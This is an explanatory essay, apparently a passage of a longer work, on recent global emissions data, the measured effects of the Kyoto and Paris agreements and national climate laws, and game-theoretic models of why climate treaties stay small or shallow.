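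Revisions can also make comparisons between reports misleading. The 2026 budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, about twice this year's projected fall, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought. UNEP's revised series shows greenhouse gas emissions falling by 0.16 billion tonnes from 2024 to 2025, a change UNEP considers too small to indicate a direction. Its 2025 report had put 2024 emissions at 57.7 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* from that year. Comparing that unrevised figure with the 58.4 billion tonnes that the 2026 report gives for 2025 would show a rise of 0.7 billion.

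*Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) describes this year's expected dip as a small reduction within an upward trend. Global fossil CO2 emissions rose from about 25 billion tonnes in 2000 to more than 33 billion in 2010, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). Much of the growth came from China, where Kyoto's targets did not cover it. Max Roser notes that coal use outside China has barely changed since the late 1980s, while China now burns more coal than the rest of the world combined.

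China's emissions have been nearly level since early 2024. Whether they rose or fell in 2025 depends on which gases and sources are counted. UNEP's preliminary data show a small rise in greenhouse gas emissions. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*, estimates that CO2 emissions fell by 0.3%, even though those from fossil fuels rose by 0.1%. India's fossil emissions are growing much faster, by a projected 4.4% in 2026, but India emits only a quarter as much as China.

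### The cuts needed and the cuts pledged

An emissions gap is the difference between the emissions that pledges or policies imply and those that a temperature goal allows. UNEP's 2026 report concludes that the world can no longer hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. It therefore measures progress against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

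| Cut in all greenhouse gases from the 2025 level | Needed for this path | If countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| By 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

The path allows emissions of about 32 billion tonnes in 2035, while the pledges imply 50 to 52 billion. The gap of 18 to 20 billion tonnes is about a third of what the world now emits.

Hindustan Times (2026) reports that countries would have to cut emissions by an average of 5.7% a year for ten years to follow the path. Fossil CO2 emissions fell by 5.7% in 2020, when governments shut down much of the world economy. Lockdowns are a poor model for these cuts, though, because they left power stations and cars in place to start up again. The path also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. Methods other than conventional ones such as planting forests now remove less CO2 each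 year than the world emits from fossil sources in half an hour.

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to NDTV (2026). UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their NDCs, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Failing to carry out the NDCs would add about 0.2°C. The gap between 2.6°C and the Paris goals is much larger, and it exists because governments promised too little.

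According to Mail & Guardian (2026), only six members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. This may reflect how the targets were set more than the countries' efforts. India's target, for example, limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so India can meet it while its total emissions rise.

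The gap between pledges and policies also appeared to narrow in 2026, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement.

### Why the projections have improved since 2015

*Emissions Gap Report 2025*, a summary reposted by eaarthnet (2025), gives UNEP's warming projections when governments adopted the Paris Agreement as 3 to 3.5°C. Health Policy Watch reports that projections based on current policies have since fallen by about 1°C. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout* (2025) gives a larger drop, from 4°C to 2.6°C. The improvement is substantial on any of these figures, though its size depends on whether the projections assume that countries keep their pledges.

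Some of the year-to-year change in projected warming comes from revised methods and data. In 2025 the projection based on full delivery of the pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of this fall to changes in method and warns that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that the projection was back up to 2.6°C a year later, because of that withdrawal and higher estimates of past emissions. Adjustments of 0.1°C can hide the effect of a whole round of pledges, but any one of them is too small to account for a full degree.

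Technology explains more of it. Since 2015, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP's scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. Coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than projected.

But governments paid for much of this technology while it was still expensive. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity, and Chinese authorities later supported the factories that made panels cheap. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of technology from that of policy, and the treaties' share is even harder to estimate. Germany had accepted a Kyoto target before it passed its solar law, so Kyoto may have helped indirectly, but Germany also had a strong green movement that wanted such a law anyway.

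### Estimating the effect of Kyoto

A treaty's effect is the difference between emissions under it and what they would have been without it. Economists cannot observe the second quantity, the counterfactual, so they estimate it from other countries. Suppose a treaty's members emitted 100 units before it and 95 afterwards, while similar countries outside it went from 100 to 110. If the members would otherwise have reached 110 too, the treaty cut their emissions by 15. This method, called difference-in-differences, overstates the treaty's effect when members would have cut emissions anyway, for instance because their voters already cared about pollution.

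In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) tried to get around this problem by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto targets. Governments that join one treaty tend to join others, but joining a war crimes court should not by itself change a country's emissions. Using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions in the committed countries by about 7%. The method is clever, but governments that support international courts may also be greener for other reasons.

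Two later studies reached similar figures. Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso (2016), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol Fail?*, used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009 to match countries that had targets with similar ones that did not, and found that those with targets emitted about 7% less CO2. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, used countries without targets to model how the members' greenhouse gas emissions would have developed without the treaty, and found that their actual emissions were about 7% lower.

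The three studies' agreement is encouraging, but they draw on many of the same countries and years, so their results are not independent. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, built a separate comparison for each of the major emitters with targets and found very little evidence of any reduction. This may conflict less with the other studies than it appears to, because a 7% effect can easily be lost in one country's fluctuations and still show up in an average across many countries.

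The timing of the financial crisis is a more serious worry. It struck at the start of Kyoto's 2008–2012 target period and hit many rich countries harder than the developing countries outside the targets. A study that does not fully allow for this will credit Kyoto with some of the emissions cuts that the recession caused. Aichele and Felbermayr's data stop in 2007, so they exclude the crisis but also the years in which the targets applied.

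Even if 7% is right, the effect on world emissions was less than 2%, because the countries with targets produced only roughly a quarter of the world's CO2 by then. During the 2000s, world emissions grew by that much in well under a year.

### Compliance and the Soviet surplus

Countries' compliance with Kyoto looks far more impressive. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, examined the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine had emitted more than their allowances, and all nine covered the excess with allowances or credits from abroad, so all 36 complied. As a group, they beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year.

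Most of this came from the collapse of Soviet industry. Many factories in the Soviet Union and its allies that were running in 1990, Kyoto's base year, had closed by the time negotiators met in 1997. A country that emitted 100 units in 1990 and accepted a target of 100 might already have been down to 65, which gave it 35 spare units without doing anything for the climate. If it sold 10 of them to Japan, Japan could emit 10 more than its own target allowed, and nobody would emit less in return. Shishlov et al. put these surplus allowances, which critics called "hot air", at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or more than nine-tenths of the amount by which countries beat the target.

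So compliance was nearly worthless as a measure of effort. Some countries did make an effort. The 15 that made up the EU when it signed Kyoto cut their emissions by nearly 12%, against a target of 8%. But luck helped there too, because Germany had closed much of East Germany's industry and Britain had switched from coal to gas, which had become cheaper.

Kyoto's credits for emissions cuts in developing countries also overstated the real reductions. Calel and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, studied wind farms in India and found that at least 52% of the credits went to projects that investors would very likely have built anyway. A rich country that bought such a credit could emit an extra tonne at home without paying for any real cut in India.

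### Leakage through trade

Leakage occurs when a cut in one country causes emissions to rise in another. A steelmaker might move to a country without a carbon price and ship the steel back. To look for leakage, Aichele and Felbermayr also measured each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything its people consume, including imports. Countries with Kyoto targets cut their emissions at home by 7%, but their footprints did not shrink, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

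Their later paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), used data on trade between pairs of countries and found that a country's commitment increased the carbon embodied in its imports from uncommitted countries by about 8%.

Leakage would also distort the studies that find a benefit. Suppose members and outsiders each emit 100 units, and a factory that emits 5 moves from a member to an outsider. Members now emit 95 and outsiders 105. A researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that the treaty cut members' emissions by 10, although world emissions have not changed.

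China's entry into the World Trade Organization is a plausible rival explanation for the rise in imports. China joined in December 2001, and many of Kyoto's members ratified the protocol in 2002. Western companies would have moved factories to China in those years even without a climate treaty. Statistical controls can remove some of this effect, but it is hard to be confident that they remove all of it.

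*Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) tested for leakage more directly. The EU ETS is the European Union's carbon market, in which companies must hold a permit for each tonne they emit. The paper found no evidence that the market had driven manufacturing abroad. But permits were cheap in the years it studied, and factories received many of them for free, so the result does not rule out leakage at a high carbon price. Most likely, Kyoto cut emissions slightly in the countries it bound and leakage cancelled part of the gain, though how much is still disputed.

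### Paris and national climate laws

Researchers cannot study Paris in the same way, because nearly every country joined, leaving almost none for comparison. They have to compare emissions over time instead. The Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, calculated that CO2 emissions rose by about 18.4% in the decade before Paris and by 1.2% in the decade after, Mongabay reports. The growth rates in the 2026 budget imply increases of about 18% and 3%.

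This slowdown began before most governments could have acted on their Paris pledges. Fossil CO2 was already nearly flat from 2014 to 2016, as China's construction boom eased and solar power got cheaper. Paris may have helped keep emissions growth low afterwards, and we can't rule this out because we can't observe what emissions would have been without the treaty.

The American withdrawal is a limited test of the treaty's effect. According to the Los Angeles Times, the United States emitted 133 million tonnes more in 2025 than the year before, which was 70% of the combined increase in all countries where emissions rose. But much of the American increase came from cold weather and expensive gas, which led power companies to burn more coal. American fossil emissions should fall by 1.3% in 2026 as that effect wears off, even though the country has left the treaty. UNEP calculated the 0.1°C it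 attributes to the withdrawal by replacing the American pledge with current policies, so the figure measures the treaty's effect only if the United States would have kept its pledge by remaining a member.

The repeal of American climate laws probably matters more. UNEP estimates that recent policy changes have raised projected American emissions in 2030 by almost 0.9 billion tonnes, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026).

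There is much better evidence on national laws than on Paris, because governments adopted them at different times and in different forms:

- Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation*, studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. Each new law lowered CO2 per unit of economic output by 0.78% a year in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. They estimated that existing laws had reduced world emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes.
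- Stechemesser and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*, searched for sudden drops in emissions after 1,500 policies in 41 countries. They found only 63 successful interventions, with total cuts of 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Most were combinations of policies, often including a carbon price or tax.
- Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Ex-Post Evaluations on the Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing*, combined studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes. After they corrected for journals' preference for striking results, the schemes had reduced emissions by 4% to 15%.

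The first two studies' results differ so much partly because their methods detect different things. A search for sudden drops will miss a law that slowly changes which power stations companies build. Counting laws treats a vague framework act much like a strict one, and countries that pass many laws may be cutting emissions for other reasons, so the larger estimate needs some caution.

UNEP's 2026 report draws on more than 220 policy evaluations. Policies for the electricity sector reduced emissions by 9% on average, and carbon taxes and trading schemes by 5% to 13%, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The Hindustan Times reports that these results came from particular countries, sectors and periods. Governments that evaluate their policies may also run them well, so the 9% average can't be assumed to apply everywhere.

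These laws are one way a treaty can affect emissions. The EU built its carbon market partly to meet its Kyoto target. In *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. Some of this reduction may be due to Kyoto, but the EU could have created the market without it, and no other Kyoto member created anything as large.

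### Clean technology and the 2026 oil shock

According to CSIRO, 40 economies grew while significantly reducing their fossil CO2 emissions in the decade to 2025, compared with 22 in the decade before. Those 40 account for 26% of world emissions. From 2019 to 2025 the count rises to 59, though some of those declines may be due to chance. These figures cover only emissions inside each country's borders, so they could overstate the progress if emitting production moved abroad. Still, with this many countries, it is hard to argue that economies cannot grow while their emissions fall.

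Cheap clean technology is a large part of the reason. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add, and the rest still pushes emissions up. Half of the avoided emissions are in China, which has never had a binding international target.

Estimates of what clean energy has achieved vary widely because they assume different counterfactuals. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, calculate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. CSIRO reports a much smaller figure, about 0.5 billion tonnes, because it counts only how much the emissions avoided by solar, wind and electric vehicles will grow in 2026. GreenTech Lead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025* counts only clean technologies added since 2019 and finds that they avoided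 about 7% of the world's fossil fuel use in 2025.

Clean technology alone does not explain this year's projected fall in emissions. If the 0.5 billion tonnes it offset is two-thirds of the growth from rising demand, that growth was roughly 0.75 billion tonnes. Emissions would then have been about 0.25 billion tonnes higher than in 2025, but they are projected to fall by about 0.15 billion.

Most of the difference probably comes from the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which raised the price of oil. According to Business Today's *Global fossil CO₂ emissions to fall in 2026* (2026), oil emissions should fall from 12.84 to 12.59 billion tonnes, while coal emissions rise slightly. Drivers responded only where they paid the higher price. Road transport emissions did not drop in India and Japan, where governments fix the price of road fuel.

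Gulf News reports that Corinne Le Quéré, one of the budget's scientists, expects emissions to rebound when the oil crisis ends, as they did after the financial crisis and the pandemic. People who bought electric cars because petrol was expensive may keep them, so the rebound may be only partial.

### What emissions data can say about coordination

Emissions can reach record highs despite a good deal of effort to cut them, because they grow at roughly the rate of economic growth minus the rate at which CO2 per unit of output falls. If world output grows by 3% a year and CO2 per unit of output falls by 2%, emissions rise by about 1%, which is close to the recent trend for fossil CO2. If output grew by only 1%, the same 2% fall would reduce emissions by about 1%.

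The data count against the claim that people are incapable of acting. Dozens of countries have cut emissions for a decade, and many of their policies worked. But these cuts don't necessarily show coordination. A country that builds solar farms because they are cheaper than coal plants would build them even if no other country did. Showing coordination would require cases in which a country made cuts because others were doing so, even though it gave up more than it gained from its own cuts. Emissions statistics alone can't identify these cases because they don't measure what governments gave up.

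Kyoto's 7% is the closest thing to such evidence, since countries with targets apparently did more than similar countries without them. But it is ambiguous, because the countries that stayed in Kyoto had mostly accepted targets they could meet fairly cheaply, while the United States never joined and Canada left when compliance became expensive. A treaty can have perfect compliance because its targets are easy to meet, or because the countries that would have missed them are not members.

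## What game theory predicts about climate treaties

Kyoto had easy targets, and the United States did not take part. Economists had built models that predicted something similar a few years before governments negotiated the treaty. The countries in these models are well informed and calculate perfectly, yet most of them stay out of the treaty. If such a model is right, countries' payoffs are enough to explain the stall.

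### Why only three countries join

Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco published a version of the result in 1993, and Scott Barrett published another in 1994. An early account from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, draws on Barrett's work and uses a simple form of the model.

There are n identical countries. Each gains b for every unit of emissions that any country abates, meaning cuts. Each also pays (c/2)a² for its own abatement a, so every further unit costs it more than the last. If A is the total abatement of all countries, then

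payoff = bA − (c/2)a².

If a country already abates a units of emissions, abating one more costs it ca. A country outside the treaty abates until this cost equals b, its own benefit from one more unit, so it abates b/c. Treaty members choose the abatement that is best for them as a group. If there are m members, one more unit gives them a combined benefit of mb, so each abates mb/c.

Now suppose one member leaves. The sums are easier with abatement in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c. The country used to abate m units at a cost of m²/2. As an outsider it abates 1 unit at a cost of 1/2, so it saves (m² − 1)/2. But the world now abates less. The country itself abates m − 1 fewer units. Each of the m − 1 remaining members also abates one unit less, because the group whose benefits they count has shrunk by one. Total abatement therefore falls by 2(m − 1), and the country stays only if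 it would lose at least as much as it would save:

(m² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(m − 1), or m² − 4m + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side of the second inequality factors into (m − 1)(m − 3), so the inequality holds only up to m = 3. A treaty of three countries is a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so it needs no outside enforcer. In a treaty of four, a member gains by leaving. The limit of three doesn't depend on b or c, so it stays the same however bad the damage is.

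With ten countries, the numbers are:

| Treaty members | Total abatement | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A country outside a three-member treaty gets a payoff of 15.5, but would get only 14 if it joined as the fourth member. This stable three-member treaty raises total abatement from 10 to 16, while full cooperation would raise it to 100. With 190 countries, the treaty would achieve an even smaller share of the possible gain, raising total abatement from 190 to 196, while full cooperation would raise it to 36,100.

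### What the result assumes

The number three depends on the shape of the cost curve. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, replaced the square in the cost term with other exponents. With any exponent above 2, the stable treaty has two members. As the exponent falls towards 1, so that each further unit costs about the same as the last, the treaty grows until it includes every country. But it grows slowly, and their formula still gives three members at an exponent of 1.25 and only five at 1.1.

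The model also assumes that a country decides once whether to join and that the remaining members carry on without it. Governments could instead agree that the treaty takes effect only if all ten join. A country that refused would then lose 40.5, the difference between 50 and 9.5, so nobody would refuse. But if one country did refuse, the other nine could get 41.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be foolish to abandon the treaty and get 9.5. Kyoto's members faced this choice when President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and they went ahead.

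A country might also worry that others will follow it out. Harstad considers a version in which countries can leave but never rejoin, and each thinks ahead to where the departures will stop. A treaty of four is unstable, as before, so a member of a five-country treaty expects that if it leaves, another will follow and only three will remain. That outcome is bad enough to keep it in, so five is stable, and by the same reasoning so is eight. In the ten-country example, a treaty of eight would bring total abatement to 66 instead of 16, with the same payoffs but different expectations about what other countries will do.

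The basic model treats countries as identical, with no payments between them and no penalties for outsiders. Real countries differ, and Harstad reports that these differences often shrink the stable treaty, but that payments between countries can then help enlarge it.

### Large treaties with little to gain

Barrett also found that a treaty can attract many members only when it does little for them. In one of several versions of his model that FAO describes, extra abatement brings smaller and smaller benefits, and a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. When there are many countries, though, nearly all of them join only if full cooperation is hardly better than no cooperation. This is because one country's departure does the others little harm, so they have little reason to reduce their own abatement in response, and the departing country has little to fear.

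Karp and Sakamoto illustrate the pattern with an example in which a hundred countries each gain 1 by polluting, and each country's pollution does 0.05 of damage to every country. Twenty countries are just enough to make a treaty worthwhile, since a member that stops polluting gives up 1 and saves the group 20 × 0.05 = 1. If one of them left, the other nineteen would go back to polluting, so leaving gains it nothing. If the damage is 0.5 instead, two countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, so only two join, even though full cooperation would now be worth 49 to each country, compared with 4 before.

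But they show that the pattern does not always hold. In the basic model above, the treaty has three members whether the gains from cooperation are large or small. When they varied the shape of the cost curve, the gains neither rose nor fell consistently with the size of the treaty. They conclude that it is generally unwarranted to claim that countries cooperate least where it matters most. Barrett's finding is better read as a warning that many countries can sign a treaty and still make little effort.

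Kyoto fits the coalition model in that the United States stayed out, Canada left when compliance became expensive, and the effect on world emissions was tiny. But 37 countries had targets, more than the model predicts. Economists call this mismatch the paradox of international agreements, and it is common. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that environmental treaties have 25 members on average and that more than three-quarters have more than five.

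The paradox is milder for Kyoto than it looks. Many of the 37 were former communist countries whose emissions had already collapsed, so membership required no further cuts from them. If the EU counts as one player, only about ten parties remain, several of them tiny.

Short treaties are harmful because countries invest little in clean energy when they expect to bargain again soon. Harstad's own solution to the paradox relies on this problem. If a country that everyone expected to join stays out, the others sign only a short treaty, hoping it will join next time, and invest little in the meantime. The extra emissions harm the country that stayed out, so it has a reason to join from the start. In theory, this can support a much larger treaty, but it does not match what happened in 2001, when the remaining countries kept Kyoto's five-year target period as it was.

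### Repeated play and the cost of punishment

Governments deal with one another year after year, so they can make their future emissions cuts depend on what others do now. In the ten-country example, full cooperation gives each country a payoff of 50 per period. A country that cheats cuts emissions by 1 unit instead of 10 and gets 90.5 for one period. If the others respond by abandoning the treaty for good, the cheat gets 9.5 in every later period. According to the second part of FAO's account, this threat prevents cheating as long as countries value a payoff in the next period at least half as much as the same payoff now. This threshold is one half for any number of countries.

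That condition is easy to meet. A period is the time it takes others to notice the cheating and respond. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a payoff loses half its value only after about 23 years. If this were the only condition, all the world's governments could sustain full cooperation without an enforcer.

Suspending the treaty to punish a cheat hurts every country. A country that cheats gains 40.5 in that period. It loses 40.5 in a period without the treaty, but because the loss comes later, one period of punishment is not enough to deter it. The others must keep the treaty suspended for longer, and each of them also loses 40.5 in every period that they do. All ten countries would soon be better off restoring the treaty, and a country that expects this has little reason not to cheat.

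Punishing a polluter by polluting more also makes little sense for CO2, because the gas accumulates in the atmosphere. If Japan had responded to Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto by burning more coal, it would have harmed Canada and itself slightly, and Bangladesh a good deal. Trade penalties, including those proposed for climate clubs, avoid this problem because they hurt the free rider without adding CO2.

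FAO's account therefore examines how many countries can sustain full cooperation if punishing a country that cheats must never leave the punishers worse off than forgiving it. In one set of examples, the limit falls from 102 countries to 67 as abatement becomes more expensive, while the gains from cooperation more than double. This looks like Barrett's pattern, but another example in the same set has gains a hundred times as large and the limit is still 67, which supports Karp and Sakamoto's doubts about a general rule.

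Weaker treaties are easier to sustain. If countries care only a quarter as much about the next period as about this one, they can still sustain half of the extra cuts that full cooperation would require, according to Harstad's formula. Better monitoring also helps. In the ten-country example, if others detect and punish cheating only half the time, countries must value the next period two-thirds as much as this one, rather than half as much, to sustain full cooperation. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules could therefore help even without penalties, but only if other governments would act on what the reports reveal.

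Karp and Sakamoto take a more hopeful view of repetition. In their model, governments can abandon any treaty and negotiate again, without knowing beforehand which countries will join the next one. Small, weak treaties keep collapsing until negotiators happen to form a large one that its members prefer to keep. This works only if governments are moderately optimistic. If they are too optimistic, they abandon a good treaty in the hope of free riding on the next one, and if they are too pessimistic, they settle for a poor one. The succession from Kyoto to Copenhagen to Paris slightly resembles this process. However, Paris has lasted even though its pledges fall far short of its goals, and in the model members should abandon a weak treaty.

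### When the benefits go to later generations

The models so far count a benefit b for each unit of abatement, regardless of who receives it. Much of the benefit of a cut made today will go to people who are now children or not yet born.

Suppose a government counts only a fifth of the benefit because the rest arrives too late to matter to its voters. In the ten-country example, full cooperation is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 50 = −30 to it. If all ten governments think this way, having no treaty is worth about 0.4 to each. Threatening to end the treaty would not deter such a government from cheating, because it would prefer to have no treaty. The lag between emission and harm therefore weakens reciprocity, because a government gets the savings from cheating at once, while most of the harm from others' retaliation falls on the voters of later governments.

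These governments could still make a treaty they would want to keep, under which each would abate 2 units, for a total of 20. They would be cooperating perfectly with one another, but that total is a fifth of what the full benefits justify.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has argued that this makes climate change harder than an ordinary tragedy of the commons. Countries that share a fishery may learn to cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly and can reward or punish one another, but people in 2100 cannot reward or punish the people of 2026. Each generation would like earlier ones to have cut emissions, but it can leave most of the damage from its own emissions to the next. The first generation has the least reason to act, because it would pay for cuts without benefiting from any made earlier.

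Gardiner's argument is strongest for slow harms such as rising seas, and weaker for harms that today's young people will live to see. Generations also overlap, and many people care what happens to their grandchildren. A government could also borrow to pay for emissions cuts, so that the later taxpayers who benefit would share the cost. Still, he identifies a failure that the free-riding models leave out. If every country kept its promises and none free rode, emissions could still be far too high, because the people who lose most have no part in the negotiations.

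Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, draws a different conclusion from the same lag. He notes that the benefits of cutting emissions are damages avoided in the distant future, whereas people who protect a fishery soon have more fish to eat. A corrupt government with large oil reserves may value those benefits so little that it would not cut emissions even if everyone else did. Free riding then describes the problem poorly, because the government places little value on the benefits it would get for free.

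### Harstad's model of pledge-and-review

The economists Gollier and Tirole called pledge-and-review "completely inadequate" in 2015. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2020) starts from the same worry but judges the approach more favorably.

In Harstad's model, treaty members give some weight w to one another's payoffs when they set their cuts. Under Kyoto, governments negotiated all the targets together and traded concessions, so he sets w at 1, as in the coalition model above. Under Paris, each country writes its own pledge, and w is lower but still above zero, because a country that pledges too little risks having the others reject or delay the whole deal.

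In the units used earlier, each of m members now abates w(m − 1) units more than it would have done alone. For a fixed set of members, a lower w plainly makes the treaty worse. But it also makes joining cheaper, and a country now stays in as long as

m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

With w = 1 this gives three members again. In the ten-country example, smaller values give:

| Weight on other members (w) | Members | Abatement by each member | Total abatement |
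|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 2/9 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 1/9 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

As w falls to 2/9, each member's abatement stays the same, because the lower weight and the larger membership exactly offset each other. Total abatement rises because more countries take part. Once every country has joined, lowering w further only reduces abatement. The best shallow treaty achieves nearly twice as much as the deep one, though 30 is still far below 100.

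Harstad then asks why governments chose a deep treaty in the 1990s and a shallow one in 2015. Some countries take part under any rules, for reasons outside the model. EU members, for example, can't easily leave a treaty that the rest of the EU has joined. A deep treaty does better when many countries are committed in this way, and a shallow one does better when few are and many others are worth attracting. By the 2010s China and other emerging economies had become worth attracting, and several of Kyoto's original members had refused new targets. Harstad's model can also explain why many developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto's design, since they benefited from deep cuts by others without having to make any.

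Harstad says the model also fits two other facts about the treaties. Both treaties work in five-year periods, and in the model the best period length does not depend on how countries bargain. The Paris pledges lack the legal force of Kyoto's targets, and Harstad's explanation is that modest pledges tempt fewer countries to cheat.

This is a lot for one model to explain, but Harstad knew the facts before he built it. In a calculation he calls an illustration, committed countries should switch to pledge-and-review once there are 28 or fewer of them, and the EU had 28 members at the time. He got this number by choosing w so that the model would produce 195 members, so the wide participation in Paris was an input to the calculation and can't count as evidence for it. Kyoto's membership is also an assumption. With w = 1 the model predicts three members, and it reaches 37 only because Harstad treats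 those countries as committed.

The model fits events after 2015 less well. In the model, members carry out their pledges, but nearly all the major emitters later fell behind on policy. The model also doesn't readily explain why the United States would leave twice if joining requires little of members. A change of president, which the model doesn't include, explains that better.

### Catalytic cooperation

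All these models treat cutting emissions as a sacrifice that a country makes mainly for the benefit of others. Hale thinks this is often wrong. He adds a private benefit to the usual sum, so that a country acts when

its share of the common benefit + its private benefit > its cost.

Private benefits include cleaner air, safer energy supplies, new industries and the votes of people who care about the climate. These benefits vary widely between countries, as do the costs of acting. Sweden and Costa Rica had rivers that let them generate nearly all their electricity without fossil fuel. A low-lying island gains more from a stable climate than a temperate inland country does. So some countries will act even if nobody else does. The costs and benefits also change as countries act, because manufacturers learn to make the equipment more cheaply, officials copy policies that worked elsewhere, and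 the new industries lobby for further action.

Early action can draw in other countries by lowering their costs. In a hypothetical example, five countries would gain 100, 92, 84, 76 and 68 from switching to clean power, leaving aside any benefit to the climate. Switching costs 100 at first, and the cost falls by 10 each time a country switches. The first country breaks even and goes ahead. The second then faces a cost of 90 and switches too, which lowers the cost to 80 for the third, and so on until all five have switched. If the cost fell by only 5 each time, the second country would face a cost of 95 for a gain of 92, so only the first would switch.

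Hale's best real-world example is wind power. Between 1970 and 2000, Germany spent $1.9 billion on wind research and subsidies, California $986 million and Denmark $709 million. The cost of wind power fell by 85% over the period. Texas and China, which are not known for sacrificing much to protect the climate, were later installing more of it than the pioneers.

Adding countries makes cooperation harder in the coalition model, but in Hale's model it can make cooperation easier, because a larger group is more likely to include a few enthusiasts and has fewer gaps where the process can stall. He therefore likes that the Paris Agreement invites cities and companies to make their own pledges. He also sees why one country's withdrawal need not lead others to abandon their commitments. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, every other major emitter reaffirmed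 its commitment. Countries that had pledged only what suited them had no reason to drop their pledges because the United States was leaving.

This model fits the growth of clean energy much better than the others do, and it can explain why China has built so much of it without a binding international target. It is less clear that Hale is describing cooperation, which is usually defined as countries adjusting their policies to one another, and he admits that he is stretching that definition. In the example above, all five countries switch out of self-interest, and none adjusts its policy for the sake of the others.

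The process may also stop where countries no longer benefit privately from acting. Cheap solar panels give a country a reason to build solar farms, but they do not give Saudi Arabia a reason to leave oil in the ground, and they may not give a country with paid-for coal plants a reason to close them early. Hale says that governments will still need treaties, sanctions or payments if too few act on their own or if costs fall too slowly. His model does not predict how far the process will go, and it is hard to prove wrong because it is compatible with almost any pace of progress.

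### Free riding and learning together

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, models learning and free-riding together. Two countries act in turn. Neither knows how well a green economy will pay off, but each has some private information about it. When the second country sees how much the first has done, it concludes that its own cuts are less necessary, which tempts it to free ride. But it also infers that the first country had grounds for optimism, which makes cuts look like a better investment.

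With convenient numbers, the second country's best choice in Melnick's model is to bring the two countries' total abatement up to the square of the payoff it expects. Suppose it expects a payoff of 3, so it wants a total of 9. If the first country abates 2 units, the second adds 7. The first country then raises its abatement to 4. What the second does depends on what it learns from this:

| Payoff the second country now expects | Total it wants | What it adds |
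|---|---|---|
| 3 (it learns nothing) | 9 | 5 |
| 3.2 (it learns a little) | 10.24 | 6.24 |
| 4 (it learns a lot) | 16 | 12 |

According to Melnick, learning overcomes free riding when the second country's optimism is large relative to the risk of paying for policies whose returns are uncertain, so a little good news isn't enough. Bad news spreads in the same way, because a country that does little suggests to others that the investment isn't worth making.

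Melnick built the model to explain why, in his data, countries tend to pass more climate laws after others have done so, though he says this is not a causal test. He also gives examples of imitation. South Korea's president campaigned in 2020 on a Green New Deal modeled on the EU's plan. South Africa made a surprisingly ambitious pledge at Copenhagen, possibly because China, India and Brazil had just made theirs. Learning plausibly explains the Korean case. South Africa's president never explained his decision, and he could have made the same pledge to keep his country from looking worse than its peers.

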